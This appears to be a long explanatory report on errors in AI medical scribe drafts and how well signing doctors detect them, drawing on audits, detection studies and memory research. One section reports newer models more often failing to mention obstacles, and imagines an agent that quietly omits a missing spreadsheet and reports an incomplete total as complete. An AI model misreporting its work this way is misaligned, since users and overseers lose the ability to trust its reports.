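Some of the disagreement is only about whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from notes written by a language model and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That rate could be consistent with errors in one note in three. If a note has 30 sentences and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the note is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would make the share of affected notes smaller. Still, a vendor could quote the per-sentence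 rate and a critic the per-note rate while agreeing on which sentences are wrong.

The standard for accepting an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two models review 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, a second time, changing only its instructions. Under the original instructions, to reject a candidate if at all defensible, the model had accepted 9.3% of them. When told to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable, it accepted 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

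Under the strict instructions, the more lenient of the two models found errors in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice as many as the stricter model.

Auditors disagree especially about omissions, because they have to decide what the note should have contained. Omissions were 23.1% of the verified findings in Fox and colleagues' audit, far below the shares that Biro and Anderson reported. One reason is that the strict reviewers could reject an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues re-examined. If the draft mentioned Mr Marsh's penicillin rash only in a paragraph about his childhood, it would not count as an omission by this standard, but a doctor at the urgent-care clinic who looked under "Allergies" would still miss it.

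Audits that count the same thing can have closer results. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot reported omissions in 18% of drafts, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4% of notes. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the physicians relied on memory and Fox and colleagues relied on language models. A common method would make results easier to compare, but none of the studies in *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate these tools, used an established, published framework.

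The strict and lenient figures measure different things. A careful reader would want to change something in nearly every draft, though often something small. Perhaps a quarter to a third of drafts contain a mistake that is hard to dispute. Fox and colleagues judged most of their verified findings serious enough to affect treatment or safety, but their method had already removed many of the trivial ones.

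### How doctors' own notes compare

Doctors' own notes, which Ekstrom proposed as the standard of comparison, are often wrong too. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues recorded 49 primary care visits at US veterans' clinics and compared them with the clinicians' notes. The clinics did not use scribes, human or otherwise. Only 15 of the notes fully covered the medical issues patients raised. Nearly half mentioned information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect templates, which fill a note with standard text that the clinician may not check.

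They also describe a 2020 study by a different Weiner and colleagues, in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 36 physicians. Over 105 visits, the physicians left 455 findings out of their notes and recorded 181 that were false, or about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit.

Doctors also record examinations that they didn't do. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency residents through 180 visits. They could confirm only 53.2% of the body-system examinations that the notes described in checkable terms. The unconfirmed entries tended to involve body systems less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations were unconfirmed, compared with 3 of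 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals.

These studies used different methods from the scribe audits, so their error rates can't show whether the software is better or worse than doctors. A Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy made a fairer comparison by having 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. The medical publication The Hospitalist reports an especially large gap for a visit about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Background noise and face masks also widened the gap.

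The raters judged overall quality, including organisation and usefulness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a note contained false statements. The rating scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had almost no correlation (0.07). According to NEJM Clinician, Reddy's team had six raters score each note, which should reduce this problem.

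*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference in notes from 97 real visits. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%). The study came from Suki, which makes the scribe.

In both comparisons, the human authors worked from a recording and could replay anything they missed. Dr Amin would have written her note from memory between patients, so hers might have been worse than these human notes. The AI notes were also unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that research had not examined the edited note that goes into the patient's chart.

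Even if AI drafts prove as accurate as doctors' own notes, reviewing a draft is a different task from writing a note. When Dr Amin writes a note herself, she leaves out what she has forgotten or considers unimportant. A draft can also leave out things she remembers and considers important, and she has to notice that they are missing.

### Which mistakes would show

Fox and colleagues put 563 of their 618 findings into 17 groups. The table sorts those groups by what a signer would need to know to notice the mistake. The counts are rough because some groups are mixed and several findings can describe the same error.

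| What would expose the mistake | Examples | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the patient and the visit | A wrong name or sex; a physical examination during a telephone call | 135 |
| The doctor's memory of her own actions and decisions | A missing diagnosis; a planned test recorded as done; advice she never gave | 169 |
| The patient's exact words, other details of the conversation, or the source | A missing allergy; an invented date; a symptom the patient didn't have | 259 |

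A physical examination recorded for a telephone call ought to be the easiest mistake to catch. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. The clinician would know this was wrong as soon as they read it, but someone reading the note months later might not know the visit took place by telephone, and so might assume a colleague had seen the rash.

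Dr Amin would also notice if the draft called Mr Marsh a woman. Such mistakes may be less common in her clinic than in the audit, because a scribe connected to the patient's record doesn't have to guess.

Mistakes about the doctor's own decisions are less obvious, though she is the best person to catch them. One note recorded a heart tracing as performed in the clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Fox and colleagues' audit graded 44 of the 46 findings in these two groups as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. If the doctor misses an error like the first, a colleague may assume the test has been done.

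A draft can also be too certain. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had 16 specialists try two scribes at a Veterans Health Administration simulation centre. One neurologist complained that the drafts named one diagnosis, at most adding "suspected", where a doctor would list several possible ones. The doctor may well think this diagnosis is the most likely, so the sentence looks almost right to her.

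Mistakes about what the patient said are the largest category, and the draft often contains no sign of them. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the patient recalled a blood sugar result of about 7.7%, but the note gave 7.0%. A third note attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. All three notes would read normally to someone who had forgotten the patient's exact answer.

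Additions can be just as hard to spot. When a recording didn't clearly capture what a patient with chest pain said about allergies, the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. That could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A specialist in Brunner and colleagues' study described a note that gave the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them, an entry that would be worse than a blank in Mr Marsh's draft.

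Many mistakes that are hard to see do little harm. When patients said that something had started "yesterday", some notes gave a calendar date instead, based on the day the researchers ran the software. A signer would be unlikely to question such a date, but the reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 findings in this group as highly important. They gave that rating to 71 of the 111 findings about allergies and medicines.

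Serious mistakes are often omissions. Of the 13 errors that Anderson and colleagues thought could cause severe harm or death, nine involved something missing from the note. A tired signer would probably catch a wrong name or an impossible examination if she read that far, but she could not rely on noticing a missing allergy from the text alone.

### When an AI summarises its own work

Unlike a scribe, an AI agent that reports on its task is summarising its own work, including anything that went wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two of the tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

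Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a company's spending from four spreadsheets. The agent can't find one, so it adds up the other three and reports the result as the company's total spending. That total is wrong, but every other sentence in the report might be true, so an audit that counted wrong sentences would give it a good score. The user would have no reason to doubt a plausible total unless they already knew roughly what it should be.

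Omissions like this occur where the agent's work has failed, not at random through its reports. A user could check a few statements from each report, find them all correct, and still not learn about the missing spreadsheet. To find out, they would have to look at the files or the agent's work log.

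## Whether signers notice the errors

A mistake in a draft does no harm if the signer corrects it before anyone relies on the note. Her detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that she notices and corrects. Researchers have estimated detection rates for AI-drafted replies to patients and for dictated notes, and psychologists have studied for decades how well people monitor other kinds of automation. But nobody has published a detection rate for doctors who sign AI scribes' notes of their own visits, so any figure for Dr Amin is extrapolated from a similar task.

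### People who watch reliable machines

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its success rate stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

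After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had a constant success rate were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation had a varying one. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the success rate varied. The failures were evidently not hard to see, but people missed them when they also had to fly a plane.

Parasuraman and Manzey made the same link to competing tasks in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Dr Amin's lunch hour is somewhere between the two conditions of the 1993 experiment. Unlike the people in the simulator, she can finish one task before she starts the next, but she has a morning's worth of drafts to sign before her afternoon patients arrive.

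Rare errors are hard to catch even when looking for them is a person's only task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

Reading a note is a different task from searching a suitcase, and Wolfe's participants knew what kind of object they were looking for. Still, counted by sentence, errors in drafts are about as rare as tools were in the harder condition. In the review of 12,999 sentences that Fox and colleagues cite, 1.47% contained a hallucination, so a doctor who checks a draft line by line will find nearly every line fine.

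### When it makes sense not to check

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to how psychologists used the word "complacency", arguing that missed failures don't prove an operator was complacent. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator looks less often at a system that rarely fails, and she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. Researchers can call her complacent only if they show that she looked less often than she should have, given how often the system fails and how serious its failures are.

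Suppose Dr Amin needs five minutes to compare a draft with its transcript and always finds any serious mistake. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the UC Davis pilot, physicians reported serious mistakes in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, she would find one serious mistake per 94 minutes of checking, on average. If only one draft in 1,000 had a serious mistake, she would need more than 83 hours to find each one. Her patients would probably be better off if she spent those 83 hours on their care, but it is much less obvious whether 94 minutes is too long to spend catching a false diagnosis of diabetes.

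To tell whether signers skip checks sensibly or out of complacency, researchers would have to record how they check drafts as well as what they miss. A sensible signer checks more carefully where errors are more likely. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British GPs in August 2025, including 141 who used AI scribes. These users most often associated errors with visits where several people were in the room (38%) and patients with complex histories (35%). GPs who spend longer on the drafts of those visits, or open the transcript more often, are probably using their time well, but if they read every draft at the same pace, complacency is the better explanation. Researchers could also change the error rate partway through an experiment and see whether signers change how they check.

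The 1993 experiment is weak evidence for complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection dropped when the automation's reliability was constant, even when it was constantly poor and a sensible operator would have watched it closely.

A signer can also misjudge how much checking is worthwhile, because she judges the software's error rate by the errors she notices. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious mistake and Dr Amin catches three in ten of them, she will see one in only about 1.6% of drafts. She may then think serious mistakes are less than a third as common as they are, and check even less. Dr Amin also saves time by skipping a check, while Mr Marsh bears most of the risk, so an amount of checking that is sensible for her may be too little for him.

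### Twenty physicians and four wrong replies

The closest direct test involved replies to patients' messages (Biro et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the method. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty reply.

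Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five physicians flagged this last error. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty reply unedited, and only one corrected all four.

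The physicians had each patient's message next to the draft, and they could have recognised the blood clot and the ketoacidosis from the symptoms in the messages. Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics mentions whether they could also open the patient's chart. A chart might have helped with the name of the medication, but it would not have contained the current vaccination guidance. Lack of access to the source is therefore a poor explanation for most of the misses. The physicians either didn't compare the draft closely with the message or compared them and accepted the draft's interpretation.

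The physicians had not met these patients, however. Dr Amin examined Mr Marsh and decided on his treatment herself, so she would probably notice a draft that got her diagnosis wrong. The physicians also had to judge whether the medical advice in a reply to a message was good. When Dr Amin signs a note, she mainly has to judge whether it describes what happened.

Other features of the simulation make it hard to say whether physicians would do better or worse at work. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient would suffer from a bad reply. But more than one reply in five contained an error, compared with the one draft in 19 that had a serious mistake at UC Davis. If rarer errors are harder to catch, physicians would catch a smaller share of them in practice. The researchers suspected that the 14 sound replies had made the physicians less vigilant.

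Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked, since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply. At least 14 physicians must have sent a faulty reply and then called the drafts safe.

Two other figures are in the same range, though neither adds much independent support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of language models that look for omissions in notes, compares its models with physicians who reviewed text without the source document. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. This comparison may come from the same message study, so it can't be counted as a second result. According to the paper, higher figures for human reviewers come from easier tasks.

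Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which clinicians without software assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI-drafted notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians identified about a quarter of the faulty notes. But some of its findings may have been trivial or mistaken, so the clinicians may have missed much less than it appears.

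### What doctors change in the drafts

Few clinics can compare a signed note with a recording, but software can count how many words of a draft the doctor changed. At UC Davis, the vendor supplied these counts for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of the drafts (14.9%) unedited. In the median note they changed 9.0% of the words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These percentages are not a reliable measure of how carefully people read. A physician who never changes anything may have stopped reading, but one who reads every line of a good draft will also leave it alone. The UC Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, and they edited far more drafts than they found fault with. The pilot's three ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median edit in the 21 notes with data from their specialty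 was 34.4% of the words. The ratings and the edit counts may come from different visits, but these doctors evidently rewrote text that they did not consider wrong.

More detailed studies of edits show that doctors do make substantive corrections. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits with 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edited passages and coded each by what it altered.

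| What the edit altered | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical terms swapped for plain language, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

In one example, a clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to 500 mg twice a day. Edits like this suggest that doctors don't always sign whatever the software gives them.

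These percentages cover only the mistakes and omissions that clinicians corrected, not the ones they overlooked. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and compared the final notes with the drafts, not with recordings. The 195 edited passages about medication could account for nearly all the medication errors in those notes or a small fraction.

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team, Guo, Hu and colleagues, asked 30 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same health system why they edit; only one of the 30 was a physician assistant. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, fewer than the 26 who mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read and the 25 who mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion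 for lupus" instead of saying that a patient didn't have lupus, in case the diagnosis turned out differently. That edit protects the clinician and may also be more honest about the uncertainty, but it doesn't correct an error in how the software recorded the conversation.

Some of the clinicians did catch serious errors, such as a draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Others noticed omissions, mostly of what doctors call pertinent negatives, which are symptoms or conditions that the patient said they did not have. Doctors learn which of these to include for particular complaints, so they can check a headache note, for example, against a mental list. Dr Amin may have a similar list for coughs, which would help her notice that the draft doesn't mention whether Mr Marsh was short of breath. But her list might not include a rash he had as a boy.

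Suppose Dr Amin shortens the opening paragraph of Mr Marsh's draft, deletes the shoulder operation and adds "chest clear". She has changed perhaps 15% of the words, more than the median physician at UC Davis, and improved the note. But the penicillin allergy is still missing and the paracetamol dose is still half of what she told him. This happened in the message study, where at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error but no more than 45% sent any one faulty reply unedited. So for each error, at least four physicians edited the reply and left the error in.

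Surveys have a similar limitation, because doctors can only report the errors they found. Among the GPs who used scribes in Blease and colleagues' survey, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About 86% of these GPs used the same product, Heidi Health, so much of the variation probably comes from the GPs themselves or their patients. The range at UC Davis, where the physicians also used the same scribe, suggests the same. If doctors differ as much in how they check as in how they edit, an average detection rate would describe few of them well.

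### Who corrected the dictated notes

The best evidence for human review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. In their review of AI scribes, O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If Dr Amin could achieve a similar reduction, sign-off would be a strong safeguard.

The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the errors at every stage. They called an error clinically significant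 if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors, or 91%. Physicians removed 20 of the 41 that remained, or 49%. (These are net figures, since editing can also introduce errors.) Almost all of the improvement came from professional editors who corrected the text using the recording. AI scribes have no such editor, so the draft goes straight from the software to Dr Amin, who is in the position of the physicians in the last row. Zhou and colleagues warned that shifting all the editing to clinicians could lead to more errors if they can't review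 their notes adequately.

The 49% detection rate is better than that of the physicians in the message study, and it may understate what physicians can do, because transcriptionists had already fixed the easier mistakes. The physicians also seem to have concentrated on the errors that mattered, removing 49% of the clinically significant errors but only 29% of all remaining errors. However, 41 errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

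But these physicians had an advantage over Dr Amin because they had composed the text themselves. A doctor who dictated "groin mass" ought to notice "grown mass" in the transcript, although one physician signed a note with that error. An AI scribe composes the note from a conversation, so its user has no wording of her own to recognise. The scribe also leaves things out, whereas the dictating physicians had chosen what to omit themselves.

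Some physicians in the study had clearly not read their notes with any care. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. A physician could notice these marks without remembering the patient, but sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

Other errors were much harder to see. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note looked like a normal order for oxycodone every four hours.

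Even people with the source and plenty of time overlook errors. Two of the researchers' annotators independently marked mistakes in a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary English words. Still, these annotators were only looking for errors, so someone who reads a note once probably can't be expected to catch nearly all of them.

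### Supervisors who approve police reports

Police departments often add a second reader, but that reader usually wasn't at the event. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 22 years, judged 80 police reports. Axon's Draft One had drafted 20 of the reports, and the officers did no better than chance at identifying which ones.

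The ACLU cites this as some of the evidence that the technology's benefits may be illusory. The result could also reassure a police chief, since AI drafts presumably don't look much worse than other reports if experienced supervisors can't pick them out. But the officers were guessing who or what had written a report, and they could have guessed wrong and still noticed that the report gave no reason for a search. The Carnegie Mellon test, in which officers missed many planted errors, is more direct evidence of whether reviewers notice errors.

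Since readers did no better than chance at identifying AI-drafted reports, a sergeant who wanted to take extra care with them couldn't pick them out by reading. The department would have to label them.

### How many errors remain

The number of errors that reach the record depends on how often drafts are wrong and how often signers notice:

errors left = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, 5.3% of the drafts contain one serious error each, and she catches 30% of those errors. The drafts contain 20 × 0.053 = 1.06 serious errors a day, and 1.06 × 0.70 = 0.74 remain after she signs, or between three and four in a five-day week. Other detection rates give very different results.

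| Detection rate | Who achieved something like it | Serious errors left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies | 0.74 |
| 49% | Physicians who signed corrected dictation | 0.54 |
| 91% | Transcriptionists who worked with the recording | About 0.09, or one every 11 working days |

None of these numbers is an estimate for an actual clinic. The detection rates come from other kinds of documents, and the 5.3% error rate includes only the serious errors that the UC Davis physicians noticed. If they noticed half of them, the true rate was 10.6%, and a doctor who catches 30% of serious errors in her ordinary work would leave about 1.5 a day in the record. Many serious errors would never hurt anyone, because a pharmacist would question the dose or the patient would mention the allergy again.

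The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Imagine 100 errors, of which 50 are obvious, like a wrong name, and 50 leave no trace in the text, like a missing allergy. If signers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the others, they catch half of all errors, but 45 of the 50 left in the record are the kind the next reader won't notice either.

Better software would reduce the error rate, but signers might then check less and catch a smaller share of the errors. This would do the most damage where signers had been checking well, and there it could cancel the benefit. If a doctor catches 30% of errors and the software starts making half as many, fewer would remain even if she stopped reading altogether. A doctor who catches 90% of 1.06 serious errors a day leaves about 0.11 in the record. If the software's errors halve but her detection rate falls to 70%, she leaves about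 0.16, so the signed notes get worse even though the drafts have improved.

To measure how often signers catch AI scribes' errors, researchers would need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same real visits. They would list the draft's errors by comparing it with the recording, then count how many the signer corrected, much as Zhou and colleagues did for dictation. No study has done this for doctors in their everyday work, and Raka and colleagues found none that tested whether trainees catch errors in the notes they sign. The exercises they propose include planted errors, so researchers would at least know how many there were to catch.

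Researchers at Irvine already had the drafts and the final notes, so they needed only the recordings. Clinics that automatically delete recordings protect patients' privacy but make this kind of study impossible unless they keep a sample.

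## What signers remember, and how the draft changes it

A signer who doesn't open the recording can catch an error only if the text looks wrong or she remembers the conversation well enough to notice it. In Mr Marsh's case, Dr Amin would have to remember that he mentioned penicillin, that nobody mentioned smoking, and that she told him he could take two tablets at a time. Psychologists have tested memory for conversation by recording people talking and comparing the recordings with what they later recall. People forget most of the details within minutes, though what they do recall is usually right.

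### How much people retain

*How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018) reviews this research for its use in legal settings. In a typical experiment, two people talk and then, a few minutes to a few weeks later, report everything they can remember. The researchers divide the transcript into "idea units", the smallest pieces that carry information or feeling, and usually give credit for an idea in any wording. They separately measure completeness, the share of the conversation's ideas that a person recalls, and accuracy, the share of the person's recalled ideas that someone actually expressed.

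People recall only a small part of a conversation, even after a short delay. Five minutes after a conversation, study participants recalled 14% of the ideas from a problem-solving discussion and 10% of those from an unstructured chat. Among the 128 people in the second experiment, recall ranged from 0% to 40%.

People did better in an experiment that Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Remembering conversation in group settings*. The researchers put 60 young adults into groups of three. Two members of each group talked for five minutes while the third played computer chess a few feet away, and they rotated until each pair had talked. After the participants had watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics, the researchers asked them without warning to write down each conversation in as much detail as possible. People recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed and 23%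 of those their partner had expressed. They recalled 12% of what they could have overheard while playing chess.

The table sets these results, in the 20-minute row, beside figures that the same article gives from earlier studies with other delays.

| Delay | Own remarks recalled | Partner's remarks recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 23% |
| 3 to 4 days | 6% | 3% |
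| 1 week | 17% | 13% |

The percentages don't fall steadily with time because the studies used different conversations and procedures. They can't show how quickly any one person forgets, but all are well below half.

The five-minute conversations in the 2024 experiment contained 221 ideas on average. At that rate, Mr Marsh's 15-minute visit would contain about 660. If he expressed half of them and Dr Amin could recall 23% of his, she could list about 76 and would leave out about 254. Most of those she left out would be remarks that no note needs, such as "yeah" or a comment about the weather, but the penicillin rash could easily be among them.

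People remember the gist of a conversation better than its details. The classic example is John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, who testified to the Senate in 1973 about conversations that Nixon turned out to have taped. Dean quoted Nixon as saying that "a million dollars is no problem". On the tape, Nixon said something similar, but eight days later than Dean had testified. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes and concluded that Dean was wrong about many details but right about the fundamentals. Dean would surely have objected to a summary in which Nixon refused to discuss the money, but he might well have signed one with the wrong date.

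An Australian judge has applied the same distinction to evidence in court, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*. The judge held that witnesses who remember only the gist of a conversation should give it in indirect speech, so that the form of their evidence matches their memory. With an AI draft, the software determines how exact the wording is, regardless of how much the signer remembers. A doctor who remembered only that a patient had mentioned a recent blood sugar result could not tell whether the note should give 7.7% or 7.0%.

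People also remember jokes and out-of-place comments better than routine remarks, though a routine remark can be important. Dr Amin may remember Mr Marsh's shoulder because it was an odd thing to bring up while taking off a jumper. She may be less likely to remember a childhood reaction to penicillin, because she hears that kind of thing every week.

Professionals miss details too. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a study of experienced investigators who had interviewed children about suspected sexual abuse. The investigators meant their notes to be verbatim, but a comparison with recordings showed that they left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of their own utterances. They added almost nothing that hadn't been said. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin expect that someone relying on memory some time later would leave out even more than these note-takers did.

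### Signing a day's notes in the evening

To notice an omission, a doctor has to recall the missing fact without a prompt, and people in the experiments did this very badly. But a doctor needs to recall only the important facts, and has some training in which facts those are.

People also usually remember more of what they said than of what they heard, so Dr Amin would probably notice if the draft left out her advice to rest. This wouldn't help her notice a missing mention of the rash, because it was Mr Marsh who brought it up.

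Reading the draft may make a missing fact even harder to recall. When people discuss only some parts of an event they all know about, the parts they leave out become harder to remember, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin suggest that taking notes on a conversation might also block memory of whatever the notes omit. If an AI draft has the same effect, reading about a cough, a fever and paracetamol would make it harder for Dr Amin to think of the rash. She might remember more if she thought back over the visit before opening the draft. Applying this research to AI drafts is speculative, because it studied people's own conversations.

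Forgetting is fastest at first and then slows down. Dr Amin may therefore forget more between the end of the visit and half past twelve than she would if she then left the draft until the evening. A doctor who wants to sign while her memory is good would have to do it within minutes, before the next patient comes in.

By evening, Dr Amin has also seen more patients whose visits she could confuse. People forget where they learned something faster than they forget the thing itself. After seeing five patients with coughs, she may clearly remember giving advice about smoking but attach it to the wrong patient. In the 2024 experiment, participants in a conversation named the right speaker for about 96% of the ideas they recalled, but each had talked to only two people, about different topics, less than an hour earlier.

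Police officers seem to make this kind of mistake when they write up interviews. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compared statements that officers had written on behalf of witnesses with what the witnesses had told them. Thirteen of the statements included information that the witness never mentioned. The officers may have learned it elsewhere, perhaps from another witness, and misremembered the source. If so, the error should become more common as an officer deals with more witnesses. The officers may also have added details to make an account more plausible, which would not be a memory error.

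A signer may forget errors she has already noticed. One Toronto doctor interviewed by Huang and colleagues had to remember what each draft had left out and what needed deleting, without knowing whether there would be time for corrections between patients. The doctor asked about leaving the corrections until the end of the day: "Will I remember it until then?"

### When the doctor no longer writes the note

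People remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read or hear it. This "generation effect" probably explains why people in most of these studies recalled more of their own remarks than of their partner's. Writing information down also helps. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote down what they remembered of a conversation shortly after it ended. A week later, they recalled more of it than those who had not, though their memories were no more accurate. Brown-Schmidt explains that trying to recall something makes it easier to recall again.

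Taking notes can improve memory only slightly. In an online experiment in *Snap & Write*, people averaged 0.26 on a memory test about lectures when they had taken notes and 0.22 when they had not. Taking lecture notes also differs from writing a medical note, for which a doctor must select, order and interpret what she heard.

An AI scribe takes over most of the note-taking, and some doctors think they remember less as a result, including five of the 17 in Huang and colleagues' study. One of them used to recall a whole visit within 15 seconds of looking at her own note from a month earlier, but her scribe's notes didn't have this effect. She wondered whether "it's actually the act of taking notes that solidifies things in my brain".

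Doctors in England gave similar accounts. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and vendors, around a 2025 pilot in the Midlands. A few users found that the AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not remind them of the earlier consultation. One GP needed five minutes to read what had happened at the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds to look at the GP's own brief notes. A hospital clinician described dictating a letter as a way of going over the facts, remembering the case and turning it into a narrative.

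Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians at UC Davis for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. A few who didn't use the scribe worried about losing the thinking they do while writing notes. One said that writing a note "changes and solidifies your understanding of what's going on" and sometimes led to an idea about the patient that had not come up during the visit.

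If these doctors are right, the scribe weakens the memory that its users need to check its notes. A doctor who types "penicillin, rash as a child" during a visit has to put the fact into words after hearing it, while a doctor with a scribe only hears it. The effect could also carry over to the next visit, when Dr Amin reads a note she signed but didn't compose. If she missed an error in it the first time, she is even less likely to recognise it now.

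Typing also helped one Toronto doctor notice gaps in the conversation. If the note for a patient with a fever and a runny nose looked too short, the doctor would realise they hadn't yet asked some of the usual questions. With a scribe, a doctor may not see the note until the patient has left.

All this evidence comes from interviews in which doctors described their own memories, and none of the studies tested recall. Twelve of the 17 Toronto doctors had used a scribe for less than six months, so some may just not have been used to the notes. The doctor who wondered about the act of taking notes also thought the note's presentation might be to blame. A better template could fix the presentation, but not a problem caused by the doctor no longer writing.

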